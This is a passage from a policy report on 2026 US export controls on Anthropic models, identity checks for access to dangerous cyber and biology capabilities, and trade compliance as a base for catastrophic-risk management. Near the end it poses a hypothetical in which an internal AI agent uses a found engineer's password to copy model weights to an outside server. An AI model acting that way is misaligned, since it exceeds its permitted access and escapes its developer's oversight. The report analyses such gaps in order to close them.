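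The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on its knowledge of the users. It could name the organisations that would receive Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone with an account. The exemption for foreign employees also removed most of the practical difficulty. Anthropic only had to confirm that a customer was on the list, and a power company did not have to lock an Indian engineer out of a tool the rest of the team was using.

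On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying a license was "no longer required" even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the cloud companies. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

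According to DW, which cites Reuters, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

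Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with engineers to help the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and to share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and promised to work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

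An auditor could check some of these promises, such as giving officials access before a launch. Others, such as "proactively" addressing security risks, are much vaguer, and DW doesn't mention what level of protection would be enough. If Lutnick decided that Anthropic had fallen short, the penalty would be another export restriction. Anthropic's trade compliance staff therefore have to care whether the Safeguards team keeps promises that have nothing to do with customers' names, owners or nationalities.

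### A safety decision without stated criteria

The government was worried about what Fable 5 could do if someone got past its safeguards, but it acted through a law about who may receive an item and where. Anthropic's trade lawyers and compliance staff could determine who counted as a foreign person, which copies and services the letter covered, and how to apply for a license, but they could not determine how secure the model had to be before Commerce would let it return.

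In an ordinary license case, compliance staff can often solve the problem themselves by getting a better explanation of the end use, finding out who owns the customer, or canceling one sale. In June, more information about Anthropic's customers would have done little to resolve the government's complaint. Engineers had to build a new filter, CAISI tested it, and senior people negotiated the terms.

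Officials described the conditions for ending the controls in different ways. According to Sacks, Anthropic had to fix the flaw. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could not do for it. The letter of 30 June relied on commitments about future conduct. These explanations might all be true, but a compliance officer could not have used them on the first night to list what the company had to do.

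Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, what would lead it to restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

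Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same process. The House members had asked about the power over emerging technologies, but his answer fits the military-intelligence provision better.

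Kessler also said that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the Commerce Department handled this work, and named CAISI. BIS, much like Anthropic's compliance staff, was thus enforcing a judgment about a model's dangers that others had made.

One advantage of this arrangement was speed. Within hours, Anthropic took down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, partly because companies are used to obeying export orders before contesting them. A government that discovers a dangerous model may need to act that quickly. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous releases,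 though with independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

A published rule could keep much of the order's speed. Mayer Brown proposes that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and list them under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. Developers could then test a model against the description before release. The description would be hard to write, because attackers and the people who repair software both need the ability to find flaws.

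Anthropic has begun drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score any way around a model's safeguards on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Such scores would give officials and developers a shared basis for argument, which they lacked in June. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge, and the published proposal gives no score at which a government should require a model's withdrawal.

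For now, the June executive order offers developers a voluntary process in which they may share a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The law firm HSF Kramer asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the process is after the action against Anthropic. In testimony that suggests an answer, Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the process. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

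Cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a developer will avoid such an order. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, had received its approval.

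## Identity checks for access to dangerous capabilities

When the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return in June 2026, it named the organisations that could use the model. Anthropic had been choosing users for its first Mythos model in much the same way since April, and OpenAI has similar programs for cybersecurity and biology. Many of the checks resemble those used in sanctions screening, but developers use them to decide who gets help that their models refuse to give everyone else.

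### How Anthropic admits users to Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received Claude Mythos Preview, the unreleased predecessor of Mythos 5, and used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing members largely by how much harm an attack on their software could do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate program, but neither announcement describes a way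 to challenge being left out.

A company can choose 200 well-known organisations by hand, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. On 6 October it opened Mythos to a much wider range of applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only less capable models. The program has three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest.

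| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

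Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm that breaks into clients' systems with their permission can apply for Red Team Access. An administrator must submit the firm's legal name, address and registration number, show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A well-established firm can prove its standing with a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without either must show that it registered at least a year ago, describes its services publicly and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

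Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The Leeds firm must also attest that it protects its accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in methods, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Anthropic's software enforces some of the account settings and keeps a workspace inactive until they are correct, but Anthropic seems to rely mainly on the applicant's word for background checks.

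Approval lifts only some of the blocks on cybersecurity work. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage, and its biology safeguards stay on. By default, an approved firm may use its access only on its own systems and needs a second approval to test a client's. Even with that approval, the firm's staff must run the model and review the results, and the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

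This last condition deals with the hidden-customer problem that Microsoft had with its resellers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos in the background and gives customers only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. A criminal could still misuse a list of flaws in someone else's code, but could not tell the model to attack anyone.

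Anthropic monitors approved Mythos users with automated flags and human review. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps their data for 30 days by default for this purpose. Some customers are exempt and can use the program with no data retention, which leaves reviewers much less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control, with automated monitoring still running.

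Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. In July, Anthropic offered an appeal form for the program, and its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. The current rules mention no appeal against a rejection.

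The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed concerns that could lead to refusal: that someone might divert the capabilities, that a government could compel access, or that the applicant mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. Export officials also ask about diversion and military users, and concern about compulsion is also behind Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers. The current version omits this list, so applicants know less about what might count against them.

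### OpenAI's trusted-access programs

OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity program Daybreak Access, but also still uses the older name, Trusted Access for Cyber. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not on the latest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which keep their standard safeguards. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks and gives access to models specialised for cybersecurity. Only organisations may apply for Red, and they need separate approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

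An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity process includes government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An individual who later removes the key can lose access and must repeat verification.

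Organisations describe their security work and name the account they will use. Under OpenAI's contract terms, they promise that their answers are true and that they will report any material change. They may give access to the hacking tools only to staff who need it, and may not use the tools to help "any sanctioned entities". OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If they break the terms and a third party sues OpenAI, they must cover its costs, with no limit on their liability. This liability gives a real company a good reason to supervise its staff, but it will hardly deter a shell company with no assets.

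OpenAI tells refused applicants very little, and its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The program is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI once found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them. It did not publish the number of accounts affected.

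For biology, OpenAI reviews an applicant's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on "dual-use" topics, which can serve both medicine and weapons, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. Applicants must ask their OpenAI account representative for a form, which probably favours established customers over small laboratories.

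Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2. In August, Anthropic was still setting up life-sciences access with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants and limited other biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models. Neither company has published requirements for biologists as detailed as those for security testers, although a mistake in biology could kill more people.

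### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's own programs check people who want fewer safeguards. In June 2026, the US government also took part in deciding who could use a new OpenAI model at all. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called it the first such government request before a model's release.

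OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that only a few trusted partners would get the model at first and that their participation "has been shared with the government". That wording could describe a simple notification, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first, with OpenAI sharing names and officials giving feedback. If officials could keep a name off the list, the process worked much like licensing, although OpenAI had joined it voluntarily.

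OpenAI's own framework did not require this restriction. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged the model to be below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company said that government access decisions of this kind should not become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

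The restriction lasted about two weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites Axios reporting that the White House cleared a wider release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI scheduled the release for 9 July.

Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan objected to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, described an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. An exporter that BIS turns down can read the regulations and appeal, but a company that officials left off OpenAI's list had no published standard to meet and might not have known that anyone had considered it.

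### What trade compliance does at the same steps

| Step | Trade compliance | Access to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare names and registration details with government lists | Match a person to a photo ID; confirm that the business exists |
| Beneficial ownership | Trace owners and apply a percentage rule | Not among the details Anthropic tells applicants to prepare |
| Stated use | Generally accept it unless there are red flags | Ask everyone; demand proof of past work for higher tiers |
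| Customer's security | Matters mainly for controlled technology | A condition of approval |
| Continuing review | Screen again when lists or owners change | Monitor what users ask the model to do |
| Refusal | Usually follows from a legal rule | The developer's judgment, sometimes with the US government |
| Appeal | Appeal to BIS, or petition OFAC to leave its list | Usually a new application |

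The gap in ownership checks is surprising, because a hostile intelligence service could buy a small testing firm, keep its honest, certified staff, and submit only genuine documents. Anthropic's ownership rule covers its business customers generally, so Anthropic may check the owners separately. But most applicants for Defense Access should get an answer within two days, which leaves little time to trace ownership through a chain of foreign companies.

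Judging whether a purpose is legitimate takes skills that most trade analysts don't have. Export checks also cover end use, but an analyst usually compares the stated use with a list of forbidden ones. In security testing, the same request may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It could ask to see the approval when a request looks suspicious, but a reviewer might not spot a letter forged in a real bank's name without calling the bank.

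Professional certificates help less than they seem to, because they prove skill, which also makes a criminal more dangerous. References and a record of paid work are better evidence, because they show that other people have trusted the applicant with their systems and could complain if the applicant abused that trust.

The developers also have to judge whether an honest customer can protect its access from thieves. A Red Team customer may have 75 approved users, and a hacker needs only one of their accounts. The closest precedents in trade law are technology control plans and the security conditions that the repealed AI Diffusion Rule set for model weights abroad. Limits on users and devices address account theft directly, which even a perfect sanctions check would not do.

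Neither developer appears to have published how many people or organisations apply to these programs, how many it refuses, how often it blocks approved users' legitimate work, or how many approved users it has caught misusing their access. Anthropic has said that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but not how many applicants are waiting.

The closest figures cover account bans of every kind. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, equal to roughly 3% of the number of appeals. That percentage doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers can repeat a mistake. The figures also predate Mythos. Counts of refusals, successful reapplications and confirmed misuse in each tier would let outsiders start to judge whether the checks are too strict or too weak. Those counts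 would reveal little to an attacker.

### DNA-synthesis companies as a precedent

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for about two decades, since someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers compare requested sequences with those of known pathogens and also check the customer. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common checks.

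US health department guidance, issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, recommends that suppliers confirm each customer's identity and institution and check the customer against government lists, including sanctions and export control lists. If an order matches a dangerous sequence, the supplier asks about its purpose and looks for evidence such as publications or a biosafety officer who can vouch for the work. A supplier that still has doubts can contact the FBI. As in Anthropic's tiers, most customers face a light check, and those who want something dangerous have to explain why.

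Tests have found serious weaknesses in how DNA suppliers screen orders. In 2006 the Guardian ordered a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA, and the supplier posted it to a home in London. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) describes an FBI-approved test in which the three MIT researchers used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated the software, it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

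These tests mostly worked by evading the sequence check, so they are better evidence about filters than about how well suppliers judge customers. But suppliers usually question a customer's purpose closely only after the sequence check flags an order, so evading the check usually avoids that questioning too. An AI developer that relies on automated filters to select users for closer review has the same weakness.

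A customer can also try to evade DNA screening by using a supplier outside the consortium, which may check less, or by splitting an order among suppliers that don't see one another's records. Laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house. Similarly, someone refused by OpenAI could try Anthropic, or give each company a harmless-looking part of the job.

Even a correct identity check may not settle whether a customer's work should go ahead. Canadian researchers bought DNA from a commercial supplier, used it to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published their method in 2018. They were real university virologists who hoped the work would lead to a better vaccine, but critics objected that the published method would make it easier to recreate smallpox. A supplier deciding on such an order has to judge the research itself, and so does an AI developer deciding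 on a similar request from a verified biologist.

AI developers have an advantage over DNA suppliers because they can watch how a customer's work develops and stop it partway through, whereas a supplier cannot recall a molecule it has shipped.

### Objections to the checks

Loss of privacy is the most immediate harm to honest users. Persona, which checks identities for both developers, compares an applicant's ID with a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how the system turns the selfie into a template of the person's face. If the template is stolen, the person can't change their face as they would a password. The article also reports that the venture firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

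Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company will not train models on verification data or share it for marketing. Persona stores the encrypted images and must delete them on a schedule that Anthropic sets. This reduces the number of copies but does not remove the risk of a breach at Persona. Anthropic may also ask ordinary users for ID during routine checks, which is harder to justify than asking people who want help writing exploits.

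The rules also favour people with employers. Independent researchers find many serious software flaws, yet neither company normally lets them apply for the tiers that allow offensive work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual. Persona accepted the researcher's ID, but OpenAI still refused the application, and support staff had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. The case shows that two developers can reach opposite decisions about one applicant, though a single complaint is not evidence of how common such errors are.

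Foreign researchers face further obstacles, including regional bans and, for Anthropic's highest tier, a review involving the US government. Anthropic says it is working with officials to make more organisations abroad eligible. People without special access can still use the standard models for everyday work such as reviewing their own code, and Defense Access is open to individuals. These options are reasonable substitutes for someone who repairs software, but less adequate for someone who must prove a flaw is exploitable before its maker will fix it.

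Criminals can get past identity checks with stolen documents or by paying a real person to apply. Live selfies make stolen documents harder to use, and physical keys make it harder to take over an approved account remotely. Neither stops a willing accomplice, who can pass the check and then type in someone else's questions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse and says they are used alongside other safeguards. Monitoring matters more against accomplices. For example, a user approved to defend a hospital's systems who suddenly asks for attacks on foreign banks should attract attention, even if they passed the identity check.

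Models with downloadable weights may eventually make the checks much less useful for cybersecurity. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. A criminal could then download one and avoid verification. Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Attackers could still exploit any flaws that remain unpatched when such models spread.

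## What trade compliance can contribute to catastrophic-risk management

Trade compliance staff can hold an order, refuse a customer and take a problem to the board. A developer could therefore base its catastrophic-risk work on their program, by putting one person in charge of both jobs and extending the existing checks, records and reporting lines to cover dangerous model capabilities. The developer would then avoid building a second set of controls, but only if the two jobs have enough in common.

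### Seven cases compared

| Case | Thing controlled | Trigger | Who decides | How failure shows | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance teams at Anthropic and OpenAI | Sales, shipments, staff access | Name match, license requirement or red flag | Compliance staff and lawyers; senior management for disclosures | Control tests or a regulator's inquiry | Fines, usually larger if the program was weak |
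| Microsoft's sales in Russia | Software and services | Customer on a government list | Screening staff, then OFAC and BIS | Microsoft's own review, years later | About $3.3 million |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Access to Claude | Majority owner from China or another unsupported region | Anthropic | Coordinated accounts, press reports | Customer loses access; no fine for Anthropic |
| 2025 control on model weights | Unpublished weights of very large models | Transfer abroad or between foreign holders | BIS | A copy in the wrong hands | Export penalties, never enforced |
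| November 2026 data center rule | Advanced chips | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from China and certain other countries | BIS | A tenant's real owner comes to light | Export penalties, limits on future chip purchases |
| June 2026 order | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way past Fable 5's safeguards | Commerce Secretary | Outside researchers beat the safeguards | Fable 5 offline for over two weeks |
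| Identity checks for dangerous capabilities | Help that models usually refuse | An application, then suspicious requests | The developer, sometimes with US officials | An approved user misuses the access | User loses access |

In most of these cases, the trigger was the customer's identity or location. The control on model weights used training compute as a proxy for danger. Only the June order and the identity checks were based on a dangerous capability.

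The penalties differ in kind as well as size. Microsoft could easily afford its settlement. The June order carried no fine but took a product off the market, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is unavailable. Anthropic's prospectus warns that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A finance chief would probably worry more about such losses than about another settlement of Microsoft's size.

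Several of the failures were discovered only after the fact. Late discovery is tolerable with sanctions, because a company can pay the fine, discipline the staff and repair the software, but such remedies cannot undo a pandemic.

### Why trade compliance looks like a good base

Compliance officers can refuse customers who are willing to pay, which is an unusual power in a fast-growing company. Anthropic's staff, for example, do this under the company's ownership rule. A safety researcher who distrusts a large customer, by contrast, may only be able to recommend that the sales team drop it.

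This power rests on law. An employee who knowingly ships a controlled item without a license can go to prison, while the worst penalty for ignoring a voluntary safety policy is losing a job. This difference may help explain why Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours when, according to the administration, it had earlier refused an informal request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

The compliance program also holds customer records that could help a safety team investigate misuse. If the team closes an account that was used to write malware, those records may reveal other accounts with the same owner, address or payment card. Because companies must by law keep sanctions records for years, an investigator could trace a customer long after the developer has deleted the conversations.

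Compliance analysts also routinely write down their reasons, refer hard cases upward and let testers check a sample of cases. In its September 2026 posting, Anthropic makes its sanctions lead the senior contact for difficult cases from Threat Intelligence, Safeguards, Finance and sales. The lead also sets the standards those teams use to close or escalate cases. A developer could use the same route for a suspicious order of laboratory equipment or an unexplained copy of model weights.

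Much of this was missing elsewhere in the companies when Schuett (2023) examined their governance in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Judging from public information, Schuett thought the leading developers had no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit team. Anthropic's 2026 posting mentions Internal Audit, so at least one developer has since added one of the three.

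Self-disclosure might be the most valuable habit to copy from trade compliance. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that on 10 March the Justice Department issued a single voluntary-disclosure policy for all its divisions except antitrust. Staff who are used to reporting their company's mistakes may find it easier to report that a model is more dangerous than they expected. Prosecutors usually couldn't reward such a report by dropping charges, though, because a developer that discovers its model can help design a pathogen has usually committed no crime.

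Anthropic's board already has to oversee both trade compliance and catastrophic risk. In the same filing, the company admits past trade noncompliance and tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Directors who regularly receive reports on sanctions could ask for equally rigorous reports on catastrophic risk, listing each open problem, its deadline and the person responsible.

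### Where the two jobs differ

Trade analysts mostly research who the customer is, which doesn't show what a model can do. Under its safety policy, Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, whoever its customers are. Export specialists do classify products by what they do, with engineers' help, and defenders of the anchoring idea can argue that these specialists could read a model's test results in the same way. This is partly right, but classification means comparing an item with a written description, such as one that specifies a chip's processing speed. Nobody has yet written an agreed description of a model that is too dangerous to release.

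Severe hazards may also be new. Schuett describes abilities that appear suddenly as developers build larger models, and that testers sometimes discover long after release. Users can add more abilities by training a model on specialised data or connecting it to other software. But trade rules usually follow a problem that someone has already seen, as banking law did. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress banned splitting payments to avoid these reports only after learning that people were doing it.

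*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the field's difficulties into missing scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and poor execution of what experts already agree on. Trade compliance can help most with execution. For example, if a developer has promised to log every access to its model weights, a compliance tester is well suited to finding a data center that has no logs, but cannot supply a missing method for measuring whether a model is hiding its abilities.

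Compliance work takes judgment, since the red-flag standard requires people to act on suspicion. But officials draw up the flags from earlier schemes, and an analyst who knows every trick that chip smugglers have used may still not recognize early warning signs in a model.

Sanctions lists and nationality are weak guides to which users are dangerous, even when they are correlated with danger. Suppose a developer has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are on sanctions lists. Suppose also that 100 of the 10 million would try to use the model for mass murder, and that five of those 100 are on the lists. A listed user is then more than 500 times as likely to be dangerous as anyone else, but perfect screening would stop only five of the 100. The developer has to screen anyway, so stopping those five takes no extra work, but it would be a mistake to count the screening as protection against the other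 95. The share of dangerous users who are on the lists might be much higher among hackers who work for a sanctioned government.

A release can be unsafe even if it is lawful. An American developer that gave American adults a model with no safeguards against biological misuse would probably break no export rule. A developer can close part of this gap by writing its own rules and having compliance staff enforce them, as Anthropic did with ownership. For example, it could forbid any launch until the file contains the test results, the names of the people who reviewed them and a signed approval. Compliance staff would be good at checking that the file was complete, but they could not confirm that the reviewers were right.

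Another difficulty is that export controls serve national security and foreign policy, which sometimes favour safety and sometimes don't. The June order, for example, shut out Britain's AI Security Institute. Just Security contrasts the order with the Commerce Department's position in May 2025, when the department gave up the AI Diffusion Rule on the grounds that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Models had become more capable in the meantime, but the government's quarrel with Anthropic had also become more bitter. A safety program that took its priorities from the department would have changed them when the department did.

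Governments and safety staff want many of the same things, including secure model weights and fewer customers who are state-backed hackers. A developer can cooperate fully on these goals and still decide for itself when a model is safe to release. Independent judgment is harder if the person deciding also depends on the Commerce Department for licenses.

### What prosecutors ask about AI

US prosecutors already expect compliance programs to consider AI, though for a narrower purpose. They use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when deciding whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and what to require of it afterwards. They ask whether the program is well designed, whether its staff have enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

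In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may now ask how a company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it manages AI risk as part of its wider "enterprise risk management". They may also ask what stops insiders from misusing the technology, what standard of human decision-making the company uses to judge it, and how quickly staff can detect and correct an AI system's bad decisions. These would be good questions for a developer whose agents write code and run experiments.

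The Justice Department's guidance to prosecutors on AI risk had a more ordinary purpose than preventing catastrophes. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, who gave AI-generated false approvals and documents as an example of the schemes prosecutors had in mind. Prosecutors want to know whether the company committed a crime or made one easy. If someone outside the company uses its chatbot to plan an attack, the developer may have committed no crime, and the guidance may never apply.

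Some of the older questions would be more difficult for a developer than the new ones. Prosecutors ask whether the company has an "imbalance" between the technology it uses to find business and the technology it uses to detect risk. They also ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need, whether they meet directors without senior managers present, and whether the company has ever stopped a deal because of their concerns. A developer could answer all of these questions about dangerous capabilities as well, with its safety staff in place of its compliance staff.

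The Justice Department does not prescribe where a company should place its compliance function. Prosecutors ask where the company put it, to whom it reports and why, so Anthropic's compliance department and OpenAI's split between lawyers and finance staff could both be acceptable. They don't treat these questions as a checklist, and they accept that misconduct can happen under a good program. That tolerance is sensible for bribery or sanctions violations, since no company can catch them all, but it is less suited to biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic.

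### Three scenarios at a typical developer

Suppose a developer screens names at sign-up, traces the owners of large accounts, keeps controlled files in a restricted part of its network, and has a separate team that watches for misuse. The table shows how its controls would respond to a sanctioned hacker, a domestic user who wants help with a pathogen, and one of the company's own AI agents.

| Control | Sanctioned hacker | Domestic user and a pathogen | Internal AI agent |
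|---|---|---|---|
| Name screening | Acts on a real name, blind to a front company | Blind | Blind |
| Ownership check | Acts if someone traces the owners and the records are honest | Blind | Blind |
| Export license check | Acts if the buyer wants controlled items or technology | Blind, since nothing leaves the country | Acts only if controlled material leaves or reaches a foreign person |
| Restricted network and access logs | Blind to ordinary customer use | Blind | Acts, if the agent has its own identity |
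| Misuse monitoring, outside trade compliance | Acts | Acts | Acts only if it covers internal use |
| Disclosure to a trade regulator | Acts | No trade violation to disclose | Acts only if there was a violation |

Suppose a sanctioned hacker in a ransomware gang wants code for breaking into hospital networks. Name screening catches him if he signs up under his own name, but he is more likely to use a small company in Cyprus with an unknown director. The company passes name screening, and nobody traces its owners because the account is worth only $2,000 a month.

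Three weeks later the misuse team sees requests aimed at a hospital's network and closes the account. It passes the payment details to the sanctions lead, who links them to a listed member of the gang, and trade compliance becomes useful again. Analysts search for accounts with the same details, find two more and close them, and the lawyers consider whether to disclose. The developer still doesn't know how much the model helped, or why its filter let the earlier requests through. If the investigation ends with the disclosure, any hacker who is not on a sanctions list can still exploit the same weakness.

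The second user is an American in Ohio with a $20 subscription, registered under her real name and paid for with her own card. She wants to make a virus spread more easily. She is on no list, owns no company and is a US citizen on US soil, so the sale is legal under trade rules and even a perfect trade compliance program would allow it. Only the biology filter and the misuse team could stop her. If she had been abroad, giving her a detailed, unpublished protocol might at least have counted as an export of controlled technology, though the danger would have been much the same.

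Compliance staff could help once the misuse team has flagged a customer. If she says she works in a university laboratory, they know how to confirm that independently and whom to call. They could also help design the procedure for reporting customers to the authorities. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) explains that US banks file suspicious activity reports under rules that protect them from liability and keep the reports confidential. An AI developer would want similar protection before it regularly sent customers' conversations to the police, and customers would want limits on when it could do so.

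The third scenario involves no customer. A developer tells an agent to repair failing tests on an unreleased model. The agent finds an engineer's password in a shared folder and uses it to copy part of the model's weights to an unrelated server. The agent is not on any restricted-party list and has no nationality. If the server is in Oregon, the weights have not left the country. Copying them to a server in Dublin would be an export, but perhaps one that needed no license.

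The company's restricted network could stop an AI agent from reaching and copying model weights, but the company designed it for people. The log would list the agent's activity under an engineer's name, and the compliance team might spend a day questioning the wrong suspect. Giving every agent its own identity, with permissions that expire when the task ends, would prevent this confusion. Trade staff could then establish what the agent copied and when. They could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or was trying to get around them, or whether thousands of other copies of the agent would do the same.

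Timing makes this third gap more serious. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Checks on outside customers offer no protection during that period. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of such internal use a critical blind spot.

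### What money-laundering rules have achieved

Banks have checked customers under anti-money-laundering laws for decades. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether compliance programs reduce the harm they target, and it is discouraging.

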